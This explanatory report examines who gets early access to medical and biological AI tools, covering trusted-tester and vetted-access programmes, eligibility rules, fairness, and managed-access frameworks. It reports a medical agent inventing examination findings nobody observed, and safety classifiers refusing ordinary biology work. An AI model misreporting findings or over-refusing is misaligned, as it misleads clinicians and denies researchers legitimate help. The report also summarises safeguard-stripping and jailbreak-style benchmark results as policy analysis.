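# Who gets early access to medical and scientific AI: trusted-partner programmes and their governance

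## What access programmes are and why developers use them

AI co-clinician is a medical AI system from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. It can talk with a patient over live video, guide a simple physical examination and answer doctors' questions about evidence and medicines. Google DeepMind announced it on 30 April 2026 and made it available first to selected medical institutions, not the public. It did this through an access programme, an arrangement in which a developer gives an AI system only to chosen people or organisations.

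In *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe phased work with academic and research partners in the United States, India, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They thank the medical centres taking part in "trusted tester evaluations" and say that the collaborations are not, at this stage, for diagnosing or treating disease. Hospitals in the programme can therefore study the system but not yet use it to treat patients.

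Here the developer decided who should get the tool first. Waiting has a downside, since the same announcement cites a World Health Organization forecast of a shortfall of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. Releasing a tool too quickly also risks harm, which depends a good deal on the kind of tool.

### Medical agents and laboratory tools

A medical AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of clinical work, such as taking a history, proposing a diagnosis or acting in a health record. Unlike a chatbot answering a single medical question, an agent has to choose each next question, narrow down the possible causes and continue until there is a plan. Its mistakes can reach a patient within the same conversation.

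AI for laboratory science is a broader category. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four types: assistants that support scientists under close direction, agentic systems that run multi-step research on a computer, self-driving laboratories that select and perform physical experiments in a set field, and full "AI Scientists" that also form and revise hypotheses. Biological AI tools, which are narrower than most of these, are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The most prominent example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. Its public database holds more than 200 million predicted structures.

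Scientists will normally test what a scientific AI tool proposes before anything important depends on it, so a wrong answer mostly wastes time and materials. The bigger worry is that someone could use a correct answer to cause harm. With a medical agent, wrong answers are the main danger. This distinction is less clear where software controls laboratory equipment, and King warns that AI Scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

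### From open weights to internal use

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the AI releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. She argues that more openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control. A similar scale fits medicine and biology, except that checks on users matter here as much as the technical form of the release. From most to least open, its levels are open weights, public product, public product with restricted topics, vetted access, tester programme, and internal use only.

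**Open weights.** Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026) reported a medical example from December 2026, Google's MedGemma 2, which parses health records and medical literature. Google has therefore used nearly opposite ends of the ladder for two medical systems in the same year. Openness is useful in medicine because a hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient data need not leave the building, and because outside researchers can examine the model freely.

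A developer that releases a model for download gives up almost all control over it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a company can do while it hosts a model on its own servers: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. It can publish a safer version, but the old copies stay as they are, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models come with "no undo button". Built-in safeguards can also be removed. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

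With a public product, the weights stay on the developer's servers and anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or a programming interface. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that hosting lets people use a model without being able to copy it. Because every request passes through the developer's servers, the developer can log requests, change the model quickly or withdraw a capability that turns out to be unsafe. However, the developer may know very little about its users, and closing an account does little to stop someone who can open another.

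A developer can keep a product public but restrict certain topics, usually with a safety classifier. This is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or redirects those on restricted topics. When the classifier detects restricted content, some products automatically send the request to a less capable model. The developer keeps all the control that comes with hosting the model, and can also make the classifier stricter or looser at any time.

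A stricter classifier produces more false positives, meaning harmless requests that it blocks. (The term also covers legitimate applicants whom a vetting team refuses.) Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it will block about 100 harmless ones and catch at most one harmful one. In biology, many of those 100 would come from people working on vaccines or infections, because their ordinary questions look most like the dangerous ones.

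**Vetted access** gives users who pass checks a more capable or less restricted model than the public version, which the developer limits to prevent misuse. Developers often call this "trusted access"; policy writers use "managed access" for matching the checks on users to the risk of the tool. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations the company's mainline models for legitimate life-science work. A similar programme governs access to GPT-Rosalind, the specialised model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presented in April.

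The developer can still do everything that a host can do, and it also knows who the users are. It can hold an organisation to its stated purpose and cut off that organisation alone. But Solaiman points out that a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials or screens.

**Tester programme.** Members try out and help evaluate a system that is not yet proven or finished. The medical centres testing AI co-clinician are an example. Google's *We’re launching a new AI system for scientists* (2025) similarly offered scientists in a "Trusted Tester Program" early access to AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and research plans. With few users and an agreed task, the developer can follow the work closely, change the system between phases and stop the programme if the results are bad.

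"Trusted tester" and "trusted access" programmes rely on different kinds of trust. A developer trusts testers to handle an unreliable tool carefully and report what went wrong, but trusts vetted users not to do harm with a tool that works. Good results from testers are therefore a reason to open a medical agent to more people, while good results from a biological model may be a reason to vet its users more strictly.

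When a developer keeps a system for **internal use only**, there is no outside access to withdraw. Solaiman's examples from the early 2020s are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The drawback is that outsiders cannot study the system and see only the samples the developer selects.

All the hosted options depend on the developer keeping the model's weights private. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Competing open-weight models also limit how long a restriction is useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. On that estimate,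 restricting a general-purpose model may delay free access to a comparable one by months, which is still worthwhile if somebody uses the time to prepare.

### Reasons for restriction

A medical agent may be unproven for use with patients. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested AI co-clinician in simulated consultations and found that it sometimes reported examination findings, such as sounds heard through a stethoscope, that nobody had elicited or observed. Vetting users would not prevent this, because a licensed, honest doctor would receive the same invented findings as anyone else. Developers need clinical evidence to learn how often such errors occur, in which patients, and whether doctors do better. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* calls for high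 standards of evidence, similar to those for other medical interventions.

A tool may also be dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Shevlane adds that people can modify even a system built only for good purposes to serve bad ones. OpenAI asks applicants for its biology tier to describe their organisation and what they plan to do, because the capabilities that speed up drug development could also assist harmful biological work. A clinical trial could not settle that worry, since the same accuracy helps both well-meaning and malicious users. The developer therefore has to check who the users are and what they intend to do. Laboratories that make DNA to order already screen orders for the same reason.

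Shevlane explains that developers cannot publish only the safe part of such a technology, because anyone with enough practical "how-to" knowledge for the good applications also has enough for the bad ones.

How much checking a dual-use tool deserves depends on its uplift, meaning how much it improves a person's ability to do something compared with the other resources they have. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who do a task with an AI system and people who do it from a baseline such as the internet without AI. A model that repeats virology from a textbook may alarm a reader but provide no uplift if people can already get the same information from a library.

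Some tools can be both unreliable and open to misuse. Google's own example of a question for AI co-scientist was how a disease-causing microbe spreads. The answer could be wrong, or it could be accurate and help someone who wants to cause harm. A tester programme deals well with unreliability, but it reduces the danger of misuse only by keeping the number of users small, so it protects less as it grows.

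Developers also restrict access for reasons that have little to do with safety. Hosted models use the developer's own computing capacity, so a company short of chips may have to ration access whatever it thinks of the risks. Solaiman notes that developers withhold parts of their systems because of competition and intellectual property as well as misuse, and Shevlane says that commercial factors partly motivated OpenAI's controls on GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Outsiders usually cannot tell how much each motive matters, but they can ask what would end the restriction. A restriction based on missing clinical evidence should end after a good trial, and a developer worried about misuse should be able to name a level of uplift or a safeguard that would change its mind. A restriction with no such condition looks more like a business decision.

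This is also why it matters who sets access levels. Toh and Jain describe three options: developers assign levels under their own published frameworks, as they do today; regulators set thresholds in law; or an independent body certifies the decision. They consider self-assignment fast but unverified, and legal thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse, so they favour the independent body. Shevlane also thinks developers need not make the decision alone.

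### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The first prominent case came from outside medicine. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It announced that the company would not release the full model because it feared malicious uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI instead released a version with 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at about 8 per cent of the full size.

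In May OpenAI named two mechanisms it was using to release GPT-2. "Staged release" meant publishing a family of models in order of increasing size, pausing after each to study the effects. "Partnership-based sharing" meant giving outside researchers early access to the larger models. OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version that month and a 774-million-parameter version in August, when it also reported that four research institutions were analysing the full model. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's output, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own.

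OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. The partners' findings were mixed. Cornell's survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the model already public, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help.

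Nine months without visible misuse is weak evidence about the policy, because the models may have been harmless all along, the delay may have worked, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. The episode combined a worry about misuse with something close to a tester programme, and the partners' results fed into the decision. But each stage released another set of weights that OpenAI could not recall. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and gave approved users access through an interface, so it could restrict or end that access.

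## What the programmes require and whom they admit

OpenAI now has several levels of access for biology. Anyone can use its main models under standard safeguards, and organisations that pass checks can get fewer restrictions or a specialised model.

### OpenAI's levels of access

A biologist who signs up in the ordinary way uses OpenAI's mainline, or general-purpose, models with standard safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, these safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers whose work is beneficial. The company accepts this because it prefers to be conservative about dual-use topics. OpenAI also released a free plugin for Codex, its coding agent, that connects the mainline models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. Anyone can use it to look up a protein structure, search for a sequence or find a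 public dataset.

**Trusted access for biology research** covers the same mainline models but is open only to organisations. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the institution's mission, so a cancer institute might struggle to justify a project on livestock viruses. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time after it.

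Approved uses include vaccine and diagnostic development, bioinformatics, public-health work, regulatory compliance, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", presumably the checks an investor makes before buying into a company. But each customer may use its access only for the activities in its approved application, and must tell OpenAI if those activities change.

The organisation also vouches for its staff on OpenAI's application form, which asks about channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders (periodic access reviews, separation of duties, background checks where appropriate) and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. Applicants tick the items that apply to them, but OpenAI does not say whether every item is required for admission. Once admitted, a customer must report any suspected misuse, unauthorised access or breach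 of the terms within 24 hours.

The customer bears most of the legal risk. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion", and can add new conditions. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless the customer is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can also change the terms by posting a new version, though changes do not apply retroactively.

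The form does not describe what a customer can do after approval that it could not do before. OpenAI is clearer about this in its older **special access programme**, where it lets its models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks anything to do with weaponisation or other acute risks. It continues to monitor for abuse, and its ordinary usage policies still apply. Only "select institutions" that already have a service agreement can take part, and they must request the application from their account representative. The newer form is online and open to organisations with no OpenAI account. OpenAI does not explain how the two programmes fit together.

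**GPT-Rosalind** is a separate model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine, which is the work of turning laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped to reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI judges applicants by three principles:

- **Beneficial use:** the organisation does legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit.
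- **Governance and safety oversight:** it has controls for compliance and for preventing misuse.
- **Controlled access:** only approved users can reach the model, in a secure and well-managed environment.

Two of these requirements concern the organisation and one concerns the science, so a group with an excellent project but no compliance procedures would apparently be rejected. OpenAI does not define "clear public benefit", but commercial drug development evidently counts, because its first named customers included the drug developers Amgen and Moderna. The others were the Allen Institute, a research non-profit, and Thermo Fisher Scientific, which supplies laboratory equipment. All four are large organisations, but this is only weak evidence about who else was admitted, since companies like to advertise their best-known customers.

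At launch in April 2026, only enterprise customers in the United States could qualify. By 11 September OpenAI had made the model available to eligible organisations worldwide and was ending its "research preview", the trial period before a regular service. Published prices took effect on 5 October. Eligible organisations also get later Rosalind models as OpenAI releases them. A later model may provide more uplift than the one for which OpenAI vetted the organisation, and OpenAI does not say whether it repeats the review.

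How much a scientist loses without GPT-Rosalind depends on the work. On LABBench2, a benchmark of research tasks such as finding literature and designing protocols, it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks, so a scientist lost nothing by using the public model on the other five. The largest gain was in designing DNA and enzyme reagents for cloning. OpenAI also tested the model with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of experts at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new ones. Choosing the best of ten overstates the model's typical performance, although a laboratory that can afford to test ten candidates would benefit in the same way. These results suggest that a group designing molecules has more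 to lose from exclusion than one that mostly reads papers, but they date from April, and both the public and the specialised models have changed since.

Another programme, **Rosalind Biodefense**, chooses users by purpose. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind*, it supports "trusted developers and public-health teams" who use GPT-Rosalind for early detection, preparedness, diagnostics, outbreak response and medical countermeasures, such as vaccines. False positives would affect these users especially badly. OpenAI's short description there includes no price or admission rule and does not explain how a developer becomes "trusted".

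### Anthropic's biology programme, seats and credits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, offers scientists permission to use its most capable model for advanced biology. Separately, it offers them free or cheap use of models that are already public.

Anthropic's most capable model comes in a public version, Claude Fable, and a restricted version with lighter safeguards, Claude Mythos. Biologists can get access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy for life-science companies, describes the programme as an invite-only beta for advanced researchers. Paying more is not enough to get an organisation in. As of 5 September, Anthropic had not published detailed eligibility criteria.

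Admission reduces the biology safeguards without removing them. Mythos 5.1 still runs safety classifiers for the same categories of request as Fable, but with a different threshold, so an admitted virologist may get a refusal. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it expected to open enrolment to scientists "soon". In a separate announcement, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants, but did not name them or say how many there were.

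IntuitionLabs attributes the lack of public criteria to worries about information hazards, meaning publications that could help someone cause harm. This is a good reason not to disclose exactly which questions trigger a classifier, but a much weaker one for not saying whether a start-up, a hospital or a foreign university may apply. OpenAI publishes such eligibility rules for its own programmes.

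The cheaper seats, offered through Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, have much clearer rules. Anthropic opened 10,000 of them for one year and planned to add more. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. The applicant must be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or non-profit research institution, and can then add other researchers in the laboratory. Anthropic accepts people in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering and related fields. The plan is open to institutions around the world and has a minimum of one seat, so very small groups can join.

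Biologists get less out of these seats than other scientists do. For now, Anthropic limits researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus-class models, the tier below Fable, because Fable blocks professional biology and drug-development questions as potentially dual-use. Even if Anthropic has verified a biologist's post and institution, she gets a discount but no extra capability. This makes some sense, because a professor's job title is good evidence that she qualifies for the academic price but very weak evidence of who else can get into her laboratory's accounts.

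Anthropic also runs AI for Science, a programme started in May 2025 that gives researchers up to $50,000 per project in free credits for using its models. Anthropic says any researcher may apply, but it judges scientific merit partly by the team's credentials, including its experience with AI, and by its affiliation with a research institution, so independent researchers start at a disadvantage. It also considers the project's potential impact and whether the model is suited to it, and screens proposals for biosecurity. The credits do not give access to models that are not public.

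The news site DIGIT reported that one round in summer 2026 would support up to 50 projects with as much as $30,000 each, or $1.5 million at most, and would initially emphasise biology and biomedical research. By late October, Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) listed 20 partner organisations and reported hundreds of supported projects.

### The programmes compared

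In the table, "no information" means that the announcements, forms and terms described above do not cover the point. Other contracts between the company and its customers may cover it.

| | OpenAI: trusted access for biology | OpenAI: special access | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic: seats for scientists | Anthropic: AI for Science credits |
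|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eligible applicants** | Organisations doing legitimate life-science work | Select institutions with a service agreement | Organisations that pass a qualification and safety review | "Trusted developers" and public-health teams | Invited researchers | Heads of academic and non-profit research groups | Any researcher, but attachment to an institution counts |
| **Country** | No information | No information | US at launch; worldwide by September 2026 | No information | No information | Worldwide | No information |
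| **Proof required** | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, research purpose, internal controls | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | Public benefit, governance, secure environment | No information | IntuitionLabs found no detailed public criteria in September 2026 | Verification of post and institution | Credentials, impact, feasibility, biosecurity screening |
| **Price** | No information | No information | Published prices since 5 October 2026 | No information | $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.1 | Free, or $15 a month for premium | Free credits, up to $50,000 a project |
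| **What is unlocked** | Approved biology work on mainline models; no list of relaxed safeguards | More detailed dual-use answers; weaponisation stays blocked | Specialised biology model | GPT-Rosalind for defensive work | Mythos with reduced biology safeguards | Public models; Opus-class only for biology and chemistry | Public models |
| **Monitoring** | Customer oversees its users and reports problems within 24 hours | OpenAI monitors for abuse | Customer restricts access to approved users | No information | Safety classifiers still run | No information | No information |
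| **Appeal** | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information |
| **Freedom to publish** | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information | No information |

(Tokens are the word fragments in which developers measure and charge for text.)

The gaps in the bottom two rows matter to scientists. An applicant may be refused because of a mistake on the form or because the reviewer misunderstood the project, and without a route of appeal can only apply again. OpenAI can also suspend an admitted laboratory in the middle of a project and does not promise to give reasons. IntuitionLabs calls Anthropic's redirection of biology questions "appealable" but describes no procedure.

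OpenAI's biology form neither bans publishing nor guarantees the right to publish. Scientists need to be able to publish their results and to report when a model gave bad answers or its safeguards hindered their work. Developers could reasonably ask to see a paper first if it might reveal a way around the safeguards, but they would have less excuse for holding back an unflattering evaluation.

Restricted access also makes published results harder to check. Suppose a group uses Mythos 5.1 for a virology paper and a reader repeats the analysis with Fable 5.1. Fable may redirect the question to Opus 5, a less capable model, and the reader will get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the science. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record the exact model, the time of each request and any switch to another model. These records would help the reader understand the discrepancy but would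 not resolve it.

The published rules also show little about how the companies apply them. In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how many people or organisations apply, how many it refuses, or why. Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of projects" covers only those it accepted. The summer round had 50 places, so its acceptance rate would be about 83% if 60 teams applied but under 1% if 6,000 did. It is also unclear whether OpenAI inspects an applicant's insider controls or relies on a signature. Both companies could publish application and refusal totals by country and type of organisation without helping attackers.

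### Who has trouble getting in

The rules are hardest on people who work alone. A retired professor or a freelance bioinformatician has no organisation to confirm an affiliation, so they cannot get OpenAI's trusted access or GPT-Rosalind. They are also unlikely to qualify for one of Anthropic's seats as the head of a research group. They can apply for Anthropic's credits. Otherwise, they can use the public models, with standard safeguards, and OpenAI's free plugin.

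Small companies can apply to OpenAI, but they may find its conditions hard to meet. One condition is separation of duties, which means, for example, that the person who grants access to a system should not also check how people use it. In a start-up with three employees, the founder might have to do both and also be the named person who watches for insider threats. The promise to cover OpenAI's costs is another obstacle, because a large drug company can absorb a claim that would bankrupt a small one. Small companies do not qualify for Anthropic's academic seats because they are run for profit.

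Hospitals can apply for OpenAI's trusted access because its approved uses include clinical and public-health work, but their chances depend on the kind of hospital. A university hospital probably has a research office and compliance staff, while a district hospital may have neither, and few of its doctors lead research groups. Google's first partners for AI co-clinician were also academic and research institutions. Relying on such partners to test an unproven medical agent is a problem for the evidence as well as for fairness, because results from teaching hospitals may not hold in places with fewer specialists and older equipment.

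Poorer countries face several of these difficulties at once. GPT-Rosalind went to American organisations first, and although it is now available worldwide, applicants everywhere have to meet the same governance and security standards. Anthropic's free seats are much better in this respect, since a laboratory in Malawi gets the same seat as one in Boston, but they exclude Fable for professional biology. IntuitionLabs lists virology among the topics that Fable redirects, and a laboratory studying a local outbreak would have many virology questions. When awarding credits, Anthropic considers a team's previous experience with AI, which favours groups that could already afford to use it.

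None of this proves that the companies turn such applicants away. Reviewers may be flexible, and outsiders cannot tell without figures on refusals. Even those figures would not include people who read the conditions, conclude that they have no chance and do not apply.

### Fair ways to share access

Medical ethicists have long written about how to allocate scarce goods such as organs and vaccines. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) sorted the simple principles into four groups: treating people equally, through a lottery or first come, first served; favouring the worst off, such as the sickest or the youngest; maximising total benefit, such as the number of lives saved; and promoting and rewarding usefulness to society. They argued that no single principle is enough and that a fair system has to combine several.

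Unlike a kidney, an AI model can be given to one person without taking it away from another. Access is scarce partly because computing capacity and the time of the people who check applications are limited, and partly because it is deliberately restricted as a precaution against misuse. For a dual-use model, it makes more sense to first refuse applicants who fail a safety check, and then apply principles of allocation to share the available places among those who pass. A lottery among all applicants would make little sense because it could admit dangerous people by chance.

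**Benefit** influences the current rules most. OpenAI wants GPT-Rosalind to go to the organisations "best positioned to advance human health", and Anthropic considers merit and potential impact when it awards credits. This is sensible if a company can predict benefit, but in practice it has to rely on credentials and reputation, which mostly measure past success. How much a group would gain from access also matters more than how good it already is. A large drug company with its own computational biologists may gain less from one more tool than a small laboratory with none.

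**Need** plays a much smaller part. Anthropic's seats favour academic and non-profit groups over companies, which is a rough way to account for financial need, but a rich university pays the same as a poor one. None of the published criteria gives extra weight to neglected diseases or to places with few other resources. Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to the principle of social usefulness. It helps public-health teams first because they can then protect other people, which is also a reason to vaccinate nurses first in a pandemic.

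Neither company mentions a **lottery**. One would suit Anthropic's credits if there were more good proposals than places. Reviewers could remove the weak and risky proposals and draw at random from the rest, so that small differences in reputation wouldn't decide the outcome. If Anthropic fills its 10,000 seats in the order it verifies applicants, it is using **first come, first served**. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel object that this rewards the well informed and well connected. The objection is weaker here because Anthropic plans to add seats, so late applicants may only have to wait.

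Several programmes require the **ability to pay**, although it is not among their principles. GPT-Rosalind has been a paid service since October, and special access requires an existing service agreement with OpenAI. Charging is not unfair in itself, since running the models costs money. It is harder to defend when the developer also limits access for safety, because an applicant's budget is unrelated to whether it will misuse a model. Fees scaled to income would let a developer recover its costs without turning away safe users who are poor.

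Anthropic grants access to Mythos by invitation, a method that is hard to assess. Anthropic may be inviting the scientists who would do the most good, or those its staff or the US government happen to know. This may not matter much for a small first group, but as the programme grows, published criteria would let scientists unknown to Anthropic make their case.

### What institutions can supply

The developers have a reasonable answer to the complaint that they favour institutions. OpenAI says its checks help it distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need. An institution can confirm that an applicant works there, review the project for biosafety, close the accounts of people who leave and investigate problems. A person working alone can do little of this. For example, lone researchers who misused the model would have to report themselves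 to meet the duty to report misuse within 24 hours.

This is a good argument for wanting somebody to supervise the user. It shows that a developer would have more trouble noticing harm caused by independent researchers, not that these researchers are more likely to cause it. Someone at a respectable organisation might also misuse the model, which is why OpenAI asks for background checks and a person to watch for insider threats.

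The supervisor does not have to be the user's employer either. With Anthropic's seats, one verified person can already add others in the same laboratory. Similarly, a university could sponsor an independent researcher for trusted access, or a national public-health agency could sponsor a group of small laboratories. But under OpenAI's present terms the sponsor, as the customer, would have to pay if the person it sponsored broke the rules and a third party made a claim. Few universities would accept that liability for someone they do not employ. To admit such people, a developer could cap the sponsor's liability or unlock a narrower set of topics for them.

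A hospital testing a medical agent needs clinicians with the time and skill to catch the agent's errors, and a way to report them. Insider-threat controls would add little. A small hospital where an experienced doctor supervises every consultation might be a good test site, even if it could not pass a security review for a dual-use biology model.

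## Arguments for restriction and proposals for checking users

OpenAI's and Anthropic's entry rules rest on a general argument about releasing AI. A developer can always publish a model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, so waiting keeps both options open until somebody finds out how dangerous the model is.

Shevlane called the alternative to publication "structured access". The developer lets people use a system at arm's length, so that they can reach its safe capabilities but not its dangerous ones. The developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape those restrictions. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), in biology too the release decision determines whether anyone can enforce later safeguards.

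### What waiting costs and what it buys

Delaying access to a model is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime, and it can also cause harm. If a restricted model would have brought a treatment forward by a year, some patients will die before the treatment arrives, so a delay can be as irreversible as a release. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis (2025) argue that treating biological AI mainly as a dual-use problem makes policy reactive. They want policymakers to promote the benefits as actively as they reduce the risks, partly by investing in public priorities. A government could follow this advice and still restrict a few models, but it would have to count a vaccine project that was refused access as a loss.

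Solaiman raises a different concern, that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, whereas openness spreads control over a technology. Checking users does not solve this, because the company still decides who passes. She also thinks waiting for long-term evidence about powerful systems is infeasible, which limits how much a developer can hope to learn from a pause.

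The argument for waiting also assumes that people cannot easily replace the restricted model with another. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, put 398 risky biology questions to 52 language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the questions. The test counted substantive answers whether or not they were correct, so it gives an upper limit on what an attacker could learn. Specialised tools are often easy to get too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 61.5 per cent of the high-performing biological tools with high misuse potential were fully open source.

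Toh and Jain reply that the free availability of weaker systems is no reason to let anyone download a stronger one. They are right as long as the stronger model provides more uplift, but this advantage shrinks as open models catch up.

How much a restriction achieves depends on whom it slows down. A government laboratory with its own model loses little when a company withholds one, while a small hospital or a lone attacker may lose a lot. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a cost-benefit model of releasing weights, points out that a release can narrow the gap between rich and poor users while increasing total dangerous capability. It recommends that before deciding whether to release, a developer write a memorandum that lists the groups affected, estimates each group's chance of getting the capability with and without a release, gives the evidence for those estimates and says what would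 make the developer reconsider.

Some evidence on the value of early access comes from cybersecurity. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. Relative to the companies without access, the members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws, but the extra repairs also brought no measurable fall in the number of flaws exploited. Mosk also warns that the restricted release created an imbalance in software security between countries.

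A head start for defenders would probably achieve less in biology than in software. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, while a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anybody. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying releases that favour defenders to milestones such as tested patches. The equivalent for a biological model might be a working diagnostic test or a stock of vaccine, which could take longer than the months by which open models trail the frontier.

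According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a fully closed model makes the defensive benefit narrow, hard to reproduce and dependent on a company's private choices. The paper favours verified access for a wider group, citing OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as an example. OpenAI has described expanding that programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. This suggests that a company can check identities on a large scale, but the figures don't show how many of those admitted should have been refused.

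### Risk levels and legitimate users

Biology has fewer working examples but several detailed proposals. One is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. It sorts tools into four risk levels and distinguishes between users who download the full model and those who reach it through an interface on someone else's server.

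| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, very low** | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| **2, low** | General model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| **3, medium** | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
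| **4, high** | Model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new laboratory data on what different variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

Above level 1, the entry requirement drops by one step if the host offers the tool only through an interface. The host keeps control of the tool this way, so it does not need to know as much about users at the start.

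To place a tool on the scale, a developer first asks whether someone could use it for any of a list of harmful purposes, such as making a toxin more harmful. The level then rises if the model was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello admit that there is no established method for this. A full assessment needs people who understand how weapons programmes succeed and fail, and most academic developers do not know any.

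The checks on users accumulate in the same way:

- **An identifiable, legitimate user** has a working email address or phone number and some connection to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological tools. An institutional email address is enough, but the host can also accept membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation.
- **A user with a reason to access the tool** also proves their identity more firmly, in a call or with a government document. The host looks for signs that the person belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference papers or an employer with a relevant mission.
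- **A user with a specific project** also shows project plans, for instance in a grant document. The host can check whether the institution supports or oversees the work, and can contact a colleague who knows about it.

These checks are lighter than those for buyers of the riskiest synthetic DNA, who often need signed approval from their biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept the difference because an AI tool supplies a design and no physical material. They think a tool connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

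Only the project check comes close to testing a user's intentions, and even a real grant does not show what else its holder plans to do. The framework therefore relies on oversight. Hosts could count requests, look for unusual patterns and question heavy users, but many of these methods are underdeveloped, according to the paper.

A more specific weakness is that the framework lets some users download even a level 4 model. Solaiman's warning about approved users sharing their access is most serious here, because they can pass on the weights themselves. Carter and Butchello would use the licence to ban users from sharing level 3 and 4 tools, and would prefer that users sign it instead of clicking through. They also suggest letting people work with the weights on protected servers that prevent downloading. For a level 4 tool, the protected server looks much safer, since a licence only gives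 the developer grounds to complain after the weights have spread.

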